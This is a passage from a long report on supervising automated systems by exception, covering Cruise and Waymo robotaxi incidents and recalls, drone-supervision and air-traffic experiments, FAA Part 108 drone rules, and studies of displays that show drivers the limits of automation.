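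Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out that Cruise did mention the dragging in the 30-day report it sent to NHTSA. Smith (2024) also noted that the law firm wrote nothing in its review about General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was a client alongside Cruise.

Regulators also supervise largely by exception, because they cannot watch every trip and rely on companies to report what went wrong. The car's software had misjudged the crash, but Cruise had footage that showed what happened, so the failure at this second level was in the company's reporting to regulators.

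On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Cruise halted its operations and faced several investigations, including one by the Justice Department. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it then cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

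### Waymo on the freeway in 2026

Waymo's freeway incidents were less severe, and the company reported no injuries or collisions from its cars entering closed lanes. The incidents are useful evidence because the same kind of error recurred after Waymo identified it and changed the software.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six incidents, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones |
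| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic |
| 9 November | US freeway, location not specified | Three cars drove through lanes that cones had closed |

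Waymo explained the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closures. In the Bay Area, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that gave other hazards too much priority may have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them. Waymo did not state how many of the seven cars made each error, or whether any car in Phoenix or the Bay Area had requested help.

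Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it drove into a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

#### The repair in June

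Waymo's internal safety committee began meeting about the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, the day after five of them occurred, and met about the Bay Area incidents the day after they happened. It restricted freeway driving both times. In June, the company recalled 3,871 vehicles. It started updating their software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and completed the update by 29 June.

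The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it *may* be in one, even if it wasn't sure. This change is likely to cause more false alarms, in which cars slow down on open freeways and create a different hazard.

Waymo also made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a construction zone, but it did not explain what the staff could now do. Before staff can help, a person or system must detect that the car has entered the zone. Late detection is riskier at high speed, because a car travelling at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

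Waymo's cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the repair. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight events involving closed freeway lanes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 6 November, the company changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

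#### The car behind the patrol cars

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across the lanes to keep anyone from passing and clear a stretch of road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, wrote that the practice had confused him too when he first encountered it, but that he had naturally slowed down and stayed behind the police.

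The California Highway Patrol was clearing debris when a Waymo robotaxi approached its vehicles. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video, filmed by a passenger in another car, in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol vehicles and then hesitates. An officer steered a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo stayed back with the other traffic.

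The car may have hesitated because its software was recalculating its path, or because it was waiting for advice. The published accounts don't show whether it requested help. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, so the officers had to solve the problem with their own vehicles.

#### The ban and the recalls

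On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department found that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

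The department noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Improving how the cars request help would not meet that condition on its own, because they must recognise what they are approaching.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. It had not finished the repair for the one about closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

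The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, TecnoAndroid reported. Something then temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer, and the collision followed. A human driver would normally remember the order and keep waiting. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November. Accounts of this collision and of the closed-lane incidents on 5 and 9 November do not show whether the cars requested help.

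### Who noticed instead

A car will not request help when its software reaches a wrong conclusion without registering any uncertainty, as in the autumn school-bus passings in Austin. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, and the Cruise car misidentified the type of impact. Some of the Bay Area cars may have detected the cones but given another hazard more weight.

Waymo's flooding recall is a more hopeful case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company wrote that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was potentially impassable. Because the software had detected the danger, engineers could require the car to stop or request help whenever it detected such a lane.

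In the incidents where the public record shows who or what noticed the problem, it was usually a person or device other than the driving software. Test drivers took over during trials. A passenger saw the construction signs, and highway patrol officers blocked the car on Interstate 280. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded many of the illegal passings. Most of these people and devices were there for another purpose, so Waymo cannot rely on them being present. The Cruise case is worse because the published findings do not show that anyone intervened before the car had finished dragging the woman.

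Waymo's safety committee met quickly, but only after cars had entered the closed lanes. It could have a better chance of preventing later entries on the same day. Of the 24 spring and autumn events that Waymo counted in these accounts, at least 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If the company can detect the first entry, such as by comparing each car's position with the state's list of planned closures or by acting on a passenger's call, it can route the rest of the fleet elsewhere. This is easiest for planned closures, which are known before any car arrives.

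California's new rules give outsiders more ways to intervene. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order to clear an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. These orders suit a fire or a police cordon better than a traffic break, which moves along the road and may end before anyone has mapped its boundary.

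The new reporting measures may still miss many of these events. A car that drives smoothly through a closed lane does not brake hard or become immobilised, and it may have no system failure to report if its hardware and software are working as designed. The rules also allow police to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation, but an officer has to see the violation and decide to act. Potter found no report of a citation for the Interstate 280 incident, even though several officers had blocked the car.

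## Drones supervised by exception, in experiments and in delivery service

When a driverless car misses a problem on a public road, investigators have to work out what it detected from whatever footage and logs survive. Researchers who simulate drones plan the problems themselves, so they know what the supervisor should have caught. They can also have people supervise the same mission under management by consent and by exception, and compare the results.

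### Experiments with up to four drones

One person can supervise several drones only if software does most of the flying. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes the control of a drone as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in the air, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and payload. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. A person who has to fly one drone by hand has little attention left for its mission and even less for other drones.

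Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for others, and the researchers told nobody which version they had.

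Management by consent produced better performance than either alternative. Cummings and Mitchell reported that it also gave participants the best situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. But they also reported that a follow-up study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. According to another account of the follow-up, management by exception did worse than management by consent, so the later evidence is unclear.

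A careless operator may let a bad proposal through under either arrangement, but an operator who is busy with another drone delays the action under consent and allows it under exception. This may explain why consent does better when the software is sometimes wrong. Delay is safer if the drone can wait, but a drone that is running out of battery may not be able to.

The exception condition in these experiments was also less automated than supervision by exception usually is in service. Researchers often describe automation with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Consent is Level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves. Exception in the drone experiments was Level 6, where the computer shows the human each action and allows a limited time to veto it before carrying it out. Operators at this level can still overlook a bad action, even though they have been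 shown it. A robotaxi that decides for itself whether to contact remote staff is closer to Level 9, where the computer informs the human only if the computer decides to.

#### Weapons fired at cancelled targets

For their own test, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people with drone, military or pilot experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones took off with a complete plan, but new threats appeared, commanders changed their orders and systems failed. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 such surprises and another with 13, some of them clustered within a minute. Three people used each of four decision aids.

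| Decision aid | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | Added highlights for busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected |

When there were few surprises, the aids made no measurable difference. When there were many, people using the active aid scored significantly lower than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The problem was a button for requesting a later deadline at a target. The active group saw busy periods highlighted in advance and kept asking for delays, which added to their work. They also treated a clash predicted for 15 minutes ahead as just as certain as one predicted for the next five. The more distant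 predictions were much less reliable, but the display did not show this.

Cummings and Mitchell regarded the active aid as the closest to management by consent and contrasted its poor performance with the result from Ruff and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the active aid suggested changes to the timetable and left arming and firing to the operator, rather than proposing each action and waiting for approval. Its poor performance is evidence against giving busy people uncertain warnings that all look alike, but only weak evidence against management by consent.

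The super-active aid used true management by exception. Its software fired when the drone had reached its assigned target, had armed its weapon and was within the permitted time. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a coloured box let the operator veto it. Commanders sometimes removed a target from the mission and announced this in a chat window. The operator had to connect that message with the software's next action.

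Across all four groups, participants destroyed eight targets by mistake, seven of them in the sessions with more surprises. Each person nominally had three opportunities for such an error in the session with more surprises and two in the session with fewer. The error rates were therefore roughly 7 in 36 and 1 in 24, although the actual number of opportunities varied from person to person.

People with the super-active aid did best on questions about what current events meant, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, in which people fail to look for evidence that the computer is wrong. They may be right, but each group had only three people and the difference in errors was not statistically significant. The manual group also made more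 of these errors, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain theirs because they fired every weapon themselves.

The better-supported lesson is that the software could not recognise an action as wrong if it met the conditions for firing. A cancelled target could still meet them all, so the software notified the operator of each action but had no reason to flag any as a problem. The operator had to find the bad one.

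Cummings and Mitchell suggested that management by exception may not be feasible where a mistaken action has very serious consequences, as with weapons, but could suit reconnaissance. Delivery falls between the two, because most errors would only lose a customer's meal, but a few could cause an aircraft to fall on someone.

Some operators in the busy sessions became overloaded. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to keep up with all four. He missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area and left another circling for nearly five minutes before realising it had stopped following its plan. He later sent two drones home, but by then the mission had suffered badly. Deliberately neglecting some machines worked better than neglecting all of them a little, but it is acceptable only if the neglected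 machines can operate unattended.

### Too early or too late

A supervisor who notices trouble still has to decide whether to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this decision in 1999 among air traffic controllers. Aviation planners were then proposing "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would step in only when something exceptional happened.

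Nobody had built such a system, so the researchers invented incidents that could happen in one. They brought together four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, and gave them mocked-up pages from future rulebooks and a static picture of a radar screen. In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reporting had also failed, just after it reported starting a climb. The aircraft might land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

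The participants first tried to predict what the silent aircraft would do. They disagreed about its altitude and destination, and the pilot doubted that most crews would follow the official procedure. One controller suggested asking the airline, which might be able to tell from engine data whether the aircraft was climbing. Others objected that this would take too much coordination.

They then considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Colleagues replied that this would suddenly make one controller responsible for a whole wave of rush-hour traffic, spaced perhaps twice as far apart as necessary. They next considered letting the aircraft continue but having each one announce its manoeuvres, and a controller protested that he could not listen to everybody while handling an emergency. Taking over only the aircraft at the front would leave those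 behind free to do something unexpected. A general warning would not help much either, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods identified three choices that constrain one another: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much freedom to take from each. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many. This slows traffic, annoys pilots who see no reason for it and can overload the controller. Waiting lets the controller learn which aircraft matter, but leaves time to instruct only a few, which they have to direct closely while other aircraft nearby still choose their own paths. By the time the evidence justifies intervening, the controller may not be able to do much that helps.

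This was an exploratory study with six people, so it cannot show how often supervisors would act too early or too late. The participants had no hard time limit and argued as a group, whereas a controller on duty would have less time and fewer opinions to reconcile. The researchers also designed the incident to be difficult. They reported the same connected choices in sessions involving turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, so the radio failure is less likely to be an unusual case.

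The San Francisco power cut fits the pattern. If Waymo had suspended rides when the first traffic lights went out, it would have stranded passengers while its cars were still driving well. By the time it did suspend them, some cars were already stuck at junctions. The staff had to choose when to act without knowing how long the lights would stay out, so the best moment was harder to identify than it looks in hindsight.

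#### Alarms and running commentaries

Dekker and Woods argued that an alarm with a fixed threshold only moves the choice to intervene early or late from the controller to whoever sets the threshold. A low threshold triggers warnings before they mean much, while with a high one the human takes over a situation that is already deteriorating. Either way, the work passes abruptly from the machine to the human.

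They also distinguished *anomalies* from *exceptions*, which an alarm can conflate. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception, in their usage, is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping or soon won't be. Two converging aircraft may need no help if both crews have seen each other and one is turning away. A computer can measure the distance between them fairly easily but has much more trouble predicting whether the crews will resolve the conflict. The distinction explains why a drone that reports every gust of wind would be a nuisance, while one that reports running out of ways to hold its course would be useful.

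As a remedy, they proposed that the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target. The supervisor could then ask what the difficulty was and look into it before the machine reached its limit. They cited experience with automated steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. The supervisors often left problems to grow because they were unsure whether intervening would interfere with the system's corrections.

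The proposal for continuous commentary is attractive when a person supervises one drone or a few. With twenty, commentary from each could recreate the burden that supervision by exception was meant to remove. The controller who refused to listen to every pilot's intentions made much the same complaint. A display that ranks the aircraft by how little margin each has left would probably help a fleet supervisor more, if the software can estimate its own margin. The study did not test such a display.

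Supervisors may also struggle to learn from experience. If a controller steps in early and nothing goes wrong, the outcome does not show whether the intervention was necessary. Dekker and Woods expected that a run of apparently needless interventions could lead controllers to wait longer, until a close call frightened them into acting early again. They based this partly on conversations with practitioners and did not measure this cycle. Replaying cases in simulation could help, as it could with test drivers' takeovers.

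### Pilots who approved the wrong plan

Because waiting for exceptions causes these difficulties, a designer might instead make the machine ask before every important action. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots catch bad proposals when a machine asks first. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction combined goals that could not all be met. In others, the automated flight systems carried out the instruction inappropriately.

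Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation from going ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

That last result makes sense if pilots check a plan by looking for what they asked for. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from real flight computers. When a pilot requests a change of runway, some computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, because the limits may no longer apply. The pilot can confirm that the new runway appears on the screen, but this does not show whether the limits are still there. Pilots do not expect the deletion and often do not check for it.

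Olson cited a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A flight computer also shows only a small part of its data at once, so the pilot has to know which information matters and remember which page it is on.

Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. A drone that proposes a new route could address both problems by showing what else would change, such as the battery left on arrival or the number of houses beneath the path. A good consent screen would make side effects at least as prominent as the change the human requested.

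These were experienced pilots working on one aircraft at a time. Someone approving plans for twenty drones would know less about each. If every drone proposed one action every two minutes, the supervisor would receive ten proposals a minute and have six seconds for each. At that speed, the supervisor could soon start approving proposals out of habit, and requiring consent would still cause delays but provide little checking. It seems better to require consent only for a few decisions with serious consequences, such as flying over a crowd or landing away from base, so that the supervisor has time to read each proposal.

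A supervisor who spots a fault may still be unable to correct it. In April 1994 an Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan crashed, killing 264 people, after the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot was set to climb while the crew tried to land. According to Olson, the crew could not work out why the aircraft was resisting them, and its design at the time did not let them overrule the autopilot by pushing against the controls. They knew that something was wrong and had their hands on the controls, but a distant drone supervisor will usually not have both advantages.

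### What a delivery drone does when it cannot continue

A robotaxi in difficulty can usually stop and wait, even if it blocks the road. A drone uses energy while it is in the air, so the longer it waits for an answer, the fewer options it has. Designers choose among a few fallback manoeuvres based on what has gone wrong.

| Manoeuvre | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The radio link drops briefly, or another aircraft is about to pass | The drone drains its battery |
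| Return to base | The link stays down and the battery has enough charge | The way back may lead through bad weather or other traffic |
| Land nearby | The battery is low or a part is failing | There may be people, cars or power lines below |
| Open a parachute | The drone can no longer fly under control | Wind carries it sideways, and it needs enough height for the parachute to open |

The choice also depends on the aircraft. Drones from Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can hover, as they do when lowering a parcel on a line. The original aircraft from Zipline, which began by delivering blood and medical supplies in Rwanda, has fixed wings and must keep moving forward to stay up, so it can circle but not hover. It carries a parachute for emergencies.

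Losing the radio link is an unusual problem because the ground station can detect it without any report from the drone. The drone normally sends regular messages, and when they stop, the station can alert the supervisor. But the supervisor can't help, because the drone can't receive instructions. Its response therefore needs to be programmed before take-off, and the supervisor needs to know that response to predict where the drone will go and warn others.

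A low battery is easier to handle if the software measures it correctly. The warning threshold has to allow for the charge needed to fly home. Suppose a drone has used 40% of its battery flying out with a tailwind and needs 55% to return against the same wind. A warning at 30% would come too late, because the drone should have turned round by the time its charge fell to 55%. The software has to compare the remaining charge with a forecast of the charge needed to return, so an error in the forecast can make it miss a low battery even when the gauge is accurate.

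Conflicts with other aircraft leave a supervisor the least time to respond. Two aircraft closing at 150 mph cover a mile in 24 seconds, and a supervisor could easily use most of that time finding the right drone on a screen, understanding the conflict and choosing a direction. The drone therefore has to detect and avoid the other aircraft by itself and notify the supervisor afterwards. Zipline has developed a system of onboard microphones that detects approaching aircraft by their sound, even if they carry no transmitter.

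#### A parachute that came loose

A drone's last fallback can fail even when the earlier safeguards work. On 9 May 2019, a delivery drone that the American company Matternet had built for a service with Swiss Post had an emergency over Zurich. Its safety system detected the emergency and released the parachute, but Switzerland's transport accident investigators found that the line between the parachute and the drone had been severed. The drone fell near a group of young children, but nobody was hurt.

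In the terms used for cars, this drone both recognised its problem and began the right response. A better alarm would have made no difference, because a supervisor could not have stopped the fall in the seconds available. Protection had to come from a stronger line or a route away from places where children play. The incident also shows why a log entry recording that the parachute opened is weak evidence of a safe landing, and an operator would want a measurement of how fast the drone came down afterwards.

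A controlled landing can also end badly if the drone misjudges where to land. In September 2022, a Wing drone in Queensland, Australia, made what the company called a precautionary landing and came to rest on an overhead power line, cutting off electricity to nearby customers. Even when the manoeuvre goes as intended, as it did here, the supervisor needs to know where the drone has landed, just as with a stopped robotaxi.

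### Part 108 and the number of drones per person

American companies that want to fly drones farther than the operator can see have had to obtain exemptions case by case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) intends to replace most of these exemptions with a standing rule called Part 108. As of early December 2026, it had not issued the final rule.

Congress set the timetable for the rule in 2024. The FAA missed its first deadline, in September of that year, and published a proposal on 7 August 2025. That gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to finish the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations had had the final text since 10 July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that a presidential order had set an earlier target of 1 February 2026, but a long government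 shutdown and a second round of public comments delayed the work. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry audience that the final rule would be very close to what the public had already seen.

The proposal would set standards for routine flights such as parcel delivery, infrastructure inspection and emergency support. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists requirements for drones to identify themselves remotely and to detect and avoid other aircraft, and for operators to obtain certification. The proposal also makes an operations supervisor responsible for the operation as a whole and has flight coordinators oversee the flights, a job much closer to managing by exception than to piloting.

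More than half of the first-round comments on the FAA's proposed rule concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Drones would generally have priority over a crewed aircraft unless it was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Critics told the FAA that rules varying by area would confuse people, and some questioned whether asking crewed aircraft to yield to drones was practical.

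Having the right of way does not help a drone detect other aircraft. A small aeroplane without a transmitter would have to yield to a drone that its pilot may be unable to see. If the drone relies on broadcasts alone, it won't detect the aeroplane either, and neither aircraft will alert the coordinator. The coordinator would then miss the encounter even though the equipment on both aircraft was working properly. The drone could detect the aeroplane if it had sensors that do not depend on the other aircraft's equipment, or if the pilot carried a cheap portable transmitter, an option the FAA asked about when it reopened the comment period in January 2026.

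AVweb reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. Meachum said the department had taken its time partly to avoid committing to technology that may soon be out of date. That concern is reasonable, but it is a reason for the rule to specify how reliably a drone must detect other aircraft, rather than leave the matter open.

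Drone companies mainly want to know what they will have to build and how many people they will have to employ. Keller Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, said at the same event that investors depend on certainty about regulation. A fixed limit on drones per coordinator would provide some certainty, but the right number depends on how the drones behave when nobody answers their requests for help.

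Suppose one coordinator supervises 20 drones, each drone needs help once in every two hours of flight, and each case takes two minutes. The coordinator receives a request every six minutes on average and is busy only a third of the time. But if a storm means all 20 drones need a decision at once, the coordinator would need 40 minutes to deal with them. If each drone can stay in the air for only ten more minutes, the coordinator will reach only five in time.

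The other 15 have to land or return safely without an answer. If they can, 20 drones per person may be a sensible number, and the coordinator can spend those ten minutes on the few with the hardest problems. If they cannot, the safe limit in this example is five, even if the job is quiet on an ordinary day. A regulator could test this by having a company simulate a storm or a widespread loss of radio links and withhold every human reply, then count how many drones come down somewhere acceptable.

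## Experiments with automation that announces its limits

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that many accidents people blame on too much automation really come from too little feedback. Ten years later, Dekker and Woods called for machines to report continuously how hard they are working. Researchers have since built displays that show drivers when a car is close to its limits, and tested them in simulators.

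### The autopilot that compensated in silence

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

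The autopilot's growing corrections were evidence of trouble, but no part of the system compared them with normal flight, so the system did not detect the problem. Norman thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for one known case, such as unusually large rudder corrections, but nobody knew how to write one that would also catch slightly different anomalies.

Norman then imagined a captain who hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it. Norman supported this with a crew's report from 1987. The second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although he was feeding the engines from another. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had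 been compensating for a large fuel leak that had left the plane about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

The autopilot had moved the wheel in front of all three crew members, and nobody had noticed until the second officer spoke. In an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel's movement, even though he had read the accident report. So a designer can't assume that a cue works as feedback just because somebody could have seen it.

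Norman's cases show that silent compensation can be dangerous, but not how often better feedback would prevent an accident. In one case, a captain became incapacitated while landing a commuter aircraft, and the first officer was not alarmed by the silence because the captain rarely replied anyway. Norman took this as evidence that poor feedback causes trouble even without automation. The case is also a reason not to expect too much of human conversation as a model for machines.

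Norman thought it understandable that designers left out feedback, since the automation works without it. He wanted them to add something closer to the informal talk of a good crew, rather than more alarms, each with its own threshold, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it without irritating people. In a later essay on driverless cars, he again warned that automation is riskiest when it does almost everything, because supervisors learn to expect that it will do its job.

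### Showing drivers the limits of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a set gap behind the car in front. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a continuous display of the system's limits with 24 drivers in a simulator. Their system kept a gap of 1.5 seconds and could use at most a third of the car's braking power. If the car ahead braked harder than that, or heavy rain blocked the radar, the gap shrank and no warning sounded.

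The display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Its movement depended partly on two quantities:

time headway = distance to the car ahead ÷ own speed

time to collision = distance to the car ahead ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 15, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and would hit the car ahead in 6 seconds if neither changed speed. The shape sank as the headway fell, grew taller as a collision came closer and widened as the difference in speed increased. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking.

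Each driver completed two 20-minute drives by hand and two with cruise control available. In each pair, one drive had heavy rain and the other had dense traffic. Drivers could turn the system on and off as they liked, so much of the difficulty was deciding when to use it. Each drive with cruise control available included 44 potential failures, which occurred only if the system was on at the time.

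| Result | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after the braking limit was exceeded | 0 | 5 |
| Early, planned switch-offs in traffic | 8 | 2 |
| Average time to answer a side question, traffic | 3.22 s | 4.54 s |
| Average time to answer a side question, rain | 2.86 s | 4.06 s |

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often. They braked at a headway of about 1.5 seconds however severe the failure was, while drivers without the display responded more slowly as failures became more severe. The difference in collisions was statistically significant, but the test treated the five collisions as independent, so it overstates the evidence if one or two drivers had most of them. Across rain and traffic, the share of interventions that Seppelt and Lee classed as safe did not differ significantly with and without the display. The display clearly improved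 braking in traffic, but the evidence that it generally changed how drivers supervised the system is weaker.

As a side task, drivers listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them, which tested whether the display took up attention. Those with the display answered faster and no less accurately, though the difference in traffic fell just short of significance. This counts against the view that continuous information distracts people and that a display should therefore stay blank until something fails.

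The display did not help in rain. Drivers tended to switch cruise control off, so they experienced few failures. The shape was also a poor cue. It froze when the radar lost the car ahead, but it also faded towards grey as the rain got heavier, which made the freezing harder to see. In traffic, the display could show the shrinking gap because the sensors still measured it, but when the radar failed, the display lost the measurement the driver needed.

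Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but their experiment compared drivers who had a continuous display with drivers who had neither a display nor a warning. It shows only that good continuous information is better than none. A fleet operator choosing between a continuous display and an alarm would need an experiment that compared the two.

### Showing that the car is uncertain

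Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of showing drivers the car's estimate of its own ability. Their study, *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, put 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. One group saw seven bars that filled as the car's confidence rose, like the signal bars on a phone. On average, these drivers took control faster when needed, but they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less than the drivers without the bars did.

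This result is encouraging for supervision by exception, because the drivers paid less attention to the road and still responded sooner. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, also found a safety benefit. Their drivers worked on other tasks while the car drove, and some saw a symbol of a confused face with open palms when the automation was uncertain. The drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, understood the situation better, and knew more about the system's fallibility. However, they trusted the automation more, the opposite of what Helldin and colleagues found.

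Both results can be good news. A driver may trust a car less after learning how often it has difficulty, or more because it signals when it is having difficulty. An average trust rating does not separate these attitudes, and neither a high nor a low rating is better in itself. The useful measure is whether the driver takes over when the car needs help and leaves it alone otherwise. Lee and Pitts tested this more directly with 20 drivers in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*. When the car's displayed confidence matched its reliability, drivers more often decided correctly whether to take over, and their trust rose.

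The effect on other tasks is less settled. *Automation Transparency* reports that an uncertainty display led to safer takeovers and trust that better matched the car's ability, but also increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. By contrast, drivers answered faster in Seppelt and Lee's study and looked away from the road for longer in Helldin and colleagues' study. The studies used different displays and tasks, so the most likely explanation is that some displays are much easier to read at a glance than others.

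More recently, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested an alert that came before the request to take over. In an online simulation, 60 people rated themselves better prepared with the alert and understood the reason for the request better, but the alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching from another task. This qualifies the earlier results, since a person absorbed in a video or a message still has to put it down and work out what is happening. The findings are mostly people's own ratings, and an online simulation is weak evidence of how they would handle a real car.

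#### Making a missed hazard visible

An uncertainty display cannot help when the car is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied this case with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car had Level 2 automation, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Each driver faced six hazards, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a car pulling out abruptly. The automation handled none of them and never requested a takeover.

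The researchers projected one of three displays onto the driver's view of the road, while a fourth group had none:

- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- a green line showing where the car planned to go in the next few seconds
- both the boxes and the line

During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, the green line ran through it, or both. A driver could therefore see a pedestrian and notice that the car had not detected them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path increased their trust most. The analysis suggested that the displays led to better takeovers by improving awareness. The researchers also divided the drivers between day and night, which left only about six people in each combination, so small differences between displays may not be reliable.

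This approach can reveal a type of failure that a request for help cannot, since the car does not need to recognise its mistake. But a person can notice that a box is missing only if they have already seen the pedestrian. Waymo's remote staff have a similar graphic of what a car has detected, and they look at it only after the car has sent a request. A missing box could help them correct a wrong answer or suggestion, but it would not alert them to trouble in a car that had not requested help.

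### Compliance and reliance

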